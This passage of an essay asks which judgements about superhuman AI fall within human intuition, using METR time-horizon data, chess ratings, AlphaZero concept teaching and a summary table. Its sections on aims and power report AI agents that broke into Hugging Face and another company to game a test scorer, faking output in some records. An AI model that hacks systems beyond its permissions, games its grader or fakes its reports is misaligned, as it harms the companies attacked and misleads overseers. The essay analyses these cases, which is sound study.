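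ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the calculation while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But over three years, even a 10 per cent change in the doubling time would turn the 512 in the table into 1,024 if it were shorter, or about 290 if it were longer.

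The most capable models have also become harder to measure. METR warned in May 2026 that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with the tasks it had. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks but still describes abilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure.

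What the trend means for ordinary work is less clear. Most of METR's original tasks were self-contained and had answers that a computer could check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam instead uses data from inside AI companies to calculate that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for flawed tasks and tools. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives a task length 33 times the OpenAI figure.

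Part of this gap arises because METR measured tasks by how long they took outsiders, and someone who already knows a project may finish up to ten times faster. If AI performance on real work improved at the same rate as on the benchmark, a 33-fold gap would amount to a lag of about five doublings, or 20 months. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend would predict. If that continues, the gap will keep widening.

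As with rapid self-improvement, people's bias about compound growth is a reason not to dismiss a 512-fold increase without considering it, but it isn't evidence that the doubling will continue.

### Ability

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge wanted to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, rejected an attempt with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia to which Yudkowsky contributed, explains the difficulty using Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move, so its programmers couldn't have predicted all its moves unless they played chess as well as it did.

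They could still predict that it would usually win. Chess ratings make this kind of prediction precise. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, her expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives about 0.99. The formula uses only the players' past results, so someone who doesn't know how the pieces move could apply it.

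An observer can't derive her beliefs about the result of a chess game from her beliefs about each move alone. Arbital gives the example of an imaginary program, RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random according to the probabilities that a human observer would give to Deep Blue's moves. Her forecast for the next move is then the same for both programs. But if Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, she should expect it to do better than she had thought, because the move probably has an advantage she missed. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it is probably a blunder.

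The general idea that a more capable agent will usually get what it is trying to get is inside the range, because people have long made this sort of judgement about each other. A villager could expect the best tracker to find a deer without knowing which path he would take. But applying the idea requires knowing what the agent is trying to do and whether it is more capable at that task. Greater skill must also be able to make a difference to the result, unlike in noughts and crosses, where a careful child can draw with any opponent.

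Studies of people's trust in chatbots show that an AI's abilities can also be very uneven. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Even the moves may become less mysterious with practice. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach top chess players ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They represented each idea as a direction in the program's internal activity. They found each direction by comparing the line of play AlphaZero selected with a worse line from its search, and looking for a direction more strongly present throughout the better line. They then tested whether an earlier, weaker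 version of AlphaZero could learn the idea from examples and apply it to new positions, and kept only ideas that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first solved puzzles based on these ideas. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions, with no explanation in words, and tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. A correct answer meant choosing AlphaZero's move:

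| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the defence of Black's king. Several moves later, it gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight. Players usually value a queen at 9 points and a bishop and knight at 6 together, and they normally give up a queen only for an immediate gain. AlphaZero gave up its queen for a long-term advantage that existed only because of the weakness it had provoked.

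The grandmasters improved on 8 of the 13 ideas, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, because there were only four players and the later puzzles may have been easier. Seeing the solutions may also have encouraged the players to look for strange moves in general.

The experiment also gives little evidence of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The teaching test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate ideas, and the comparison with human games removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 in 100. Many of the rejected candidates may have been familiar ideas or patterns that applied to only one position, but some may have been useful ideas that were too hard to teach.

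Chess also meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trained intuition unusually well. One grandmaster called AlphaZero's idea "not natural". A superhuman adviser on pension policy might recommend something that seems equally unnatural, and nobody would know for decades whether it was right.

### Aims

Yudkowsky argues that people share most of their mental machinery. But an AI didn't inherit that machinery, so its origin doesn't guarantee that it will want anything a person would want. If possible minds can differ without limit, imagining what we would want in its place is a poor way to predict its aims.

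But we can't infer which minds companies will build from an argument about all possible minds. Current language models learn first by predicting enormous amounts of human writing, which is full of people's plans, excuses and reasons. To predict it well, a model has to pick up a good deal about how people think, so its behaviour has some connection with ours that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would lack.

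The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a good test of this. Wijk and colleagues had around 1,300 records of the agents' actions and step-by-step reasoning, mostly in readable English, although they weren't always sure what a passage meant. One agent that found the message board wrote "OH MY GOD!" Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags for their tasks without breaking into the software. They still continued for days and attacked another company, which may seem odd.

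They did so because they believed the scoring program would read their records and disqualify anyone who had got a flag in the wrong way. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI hadn't set up such a check. The agents acted on a false belief, much as Sally does when she looks for her marble in the basket. So once the investigators had read the agents' reasoning, they could make sense of the attack with ordinary intuitive psychology.

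Without those records, an observer might well have wrongly guessed that the agents broke into Hugging Face during a test to steal the answers, which is the obvious reason to do it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Their reasoning was recognisable, but they were using it to get a passing score on a test that was often impossible to pass honestly, where a person might have complained to the organisers or given up.

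Records of reasoning are also limited as evidence. More than 7 per cent of the records contained output that agents had deliberately faked, although *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes all the observed fakes as tests that were easy to notice. Future developers could also train systems in ways that make the written reasoning harder to follow or less closely tied to what the systems do.

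Evidence from chess suggests that an AI can come to share human concepts without learning from human text. AlphaZero never saw a human game, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many human chess concepts in its internal activity, apparently because it had faced the same task as human players. But the overlap may shrink in a network's deeper layers. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied another chess program, which plays at grandmaster level. The study detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the program's early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper layers that drive its best play.

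Two agents can share concepts but not aims, as opposing chess players do. Arbital suggests that we may be surer of an agent's methods than of its goals. If we found an alien machine with superconducting cables, we could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. We could also try to infer the machine's goal from a simple description of what its past actions had achieved. An observer of CoinRun who used this method would have wrongly concluded that the program's goal was to reach the coin.

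People have some reason to trust their intuitions about what a text-trained system is doing now, especially if they can check them against a record. They have much less reason to trust their intuitions about what it would do with far more power or in a very different situation.

### Power and deception

People may be wary of superhuman AI because their ancestors faced stronger rivals, larger animals and better-armed neighbours. This wariness may or may not still make sense when the stronger party is a machine.

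One argument for extending our intuitive caution about powerful others to superhuman AI is that power matters whatever kind of agent has it. If another party can do me serious harm, I can't stop it, and I don't know that its aims are compatible with mine, then I have a reason for caution, whether or not it is a primate. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that groups of people have often gained dominance from fairly small advantages in technology and planning, and gives the Spanish conquistadors as an example. Smallpox and tens of thousands of local allies also helped the Spanish in Mexico, but the example still shows that the weaker side can lose much faster than it expects.

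The opposing argument is that people are projecting primate rivalry onto AI. Apes and humans compete for status and mates, so we expect a strong newcomer to want to dominate us. An AI has no ancestors that gained anything by dominating a group. The conquistadors' record can't settle whether an AI would want to dominate us, because they wanted gold and land for human reasons.

Both arguments are partly right, because wariness combines a judgement about danger with a guess about motive. Someone who feared that a large group of capable agents might break into other people's computers would have been right in July 2026, but wrong about most of the agents if she expected them to do it out of hostility to humans. Greenblatt reports that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", though they worked hard to fool an automated scorer. The investigators inferred these motives mostly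 from the agents' own reasoning, so the finding isn't certain.

People tend to assume that someone who breaks the rules will also lie about it. METR (2026) grades the two separately in a June progress report. One scale measures how far an agent knowingly went beyond its user's instructions and limits, and another measures what it did to avoid detection, so an agent can score high on one and low on the other.

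People can also fail to be wary when they should be. Cues such as size, a stare or a raised voice make us wary of people and other animals. A polite chatbot has none of these, so a person may feel safe with it even though the cues are unrelated to how dangerous it is. She also can't rely on the way it talks to spot a lie, since people can hardly do this with each other.

The thesis therefore gives some support to caution about unequal power, as long as the reasons for caution would apply to any agent, but it doesn't support a feeling that a superhuman AI must be envious, or that it must be harmless because it is friendly.

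### Effects

A superhuman AI could affect people's lives only by changing things in the world, and many of those things are familiar, such as hospitals, bank accounts and letters from a landlord. The attack on Hugging Face involved stolen credentials and a malicious upload, which a company's security staff can understand without a theory of alien minds.

People can therefore make progress by asking what a claim about AI would mean for such things. Carlsmith couldn't imagine how an AI would kill anybody, but he could have judged whether a power station would keep running if someone changed its control software. An electrician could judge it better, and neither would need to know what the AI was thinking.

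Ordinary experience also suggests that a fast mind may still have to wait for slow things. Concrete takes weeks to reach its full strength, whoever designed the building. If an AI speeds up a share s of a job by a factor k and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If half of a job goes 12 times as fast, the whole job goes about 1.85 times as fast. Even if that half took no time, the whole job would go only twice as fast.

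Figures from the AI company Anthropic show a similar difference between the parts and the whole, although the calculation may not be the right explanation for it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a METR report from November 2026. Employees who used the company's most capable internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as without AI. But since October 2025 the company's models had been improving at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). The 12 comes from informal polls and interviews about the newest model, while the 1.9 covers a year in which employees mostly had weaker ones.

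METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Either way, an employee's sense of her own speed was a poor guide to the company's pace.

An AI could also skip a slow step. Building a factory takes years, but an AI that could rent an existing one wouldn't have to wait. Anyone can judge the effect of a single fraudulent bank transfer, but a million of them in an afternoon might bring down a bank, which most people have never seen happen. Intuition about effects is most trustworthy for single events in which people and materials behave as usual.

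### The judgements sorted

The last column gives the confidence that the table places each judgement correctly, not confidence in any forecast about AI.

| Judgement | Inside or outside the range? | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast an AI with a million-fold advantage would think | Outside | Neurons and chips work on timescales too short to perceive, and hardware ratios don't give speeds of thought | High |
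| How fast today's agents finish a job | Mostly inside | METR finds them several times faster than experts on tasks they complete | Moderate |
| How a thousand agents would organise themselves | Partly inside | Wijk and colleagues found a hierarchy that a manager would recognise, but also copying and a pace that people couldn't follow unaided | Moderate |
| How far repeated doubling leads | Outside, at any scale | Growth experiments, and the gap between 512 and 10 | High |
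| Whether a stronger player will win a fixed game | Inside | Chess ratings predict results without predicting moves | High |
| Which moves it will make | Outside, though training helps a little | Schut and colleagues taught some of AlphaZero's ideas to four grandmasters | High for the limit, low for how far training can shift it |
| What a text-trained system is trying to do now | Partly inside | Investigators could explain the Hugging Face attack from the agents' reasoning | Moderate |
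| What a superhuman system would want if it had far more power | Outside | No shared ancestry, and different aims can produce the same behaviour | Moderate |
| Whether a much stronger party is dangerous | Inside for caution, outside for motive | The agents did real harm, but Greenblatt reports little sign that they wanted to deceive humans | Moderate |
| What one transfer, message or building project would do | Inside | People deal with such things daily and soon find out when they are wrong | High |
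| What millions of such events would do together | Outside | Few people have seen anything similar, and slow steps can hold back or disappear from the whole | Moderate |
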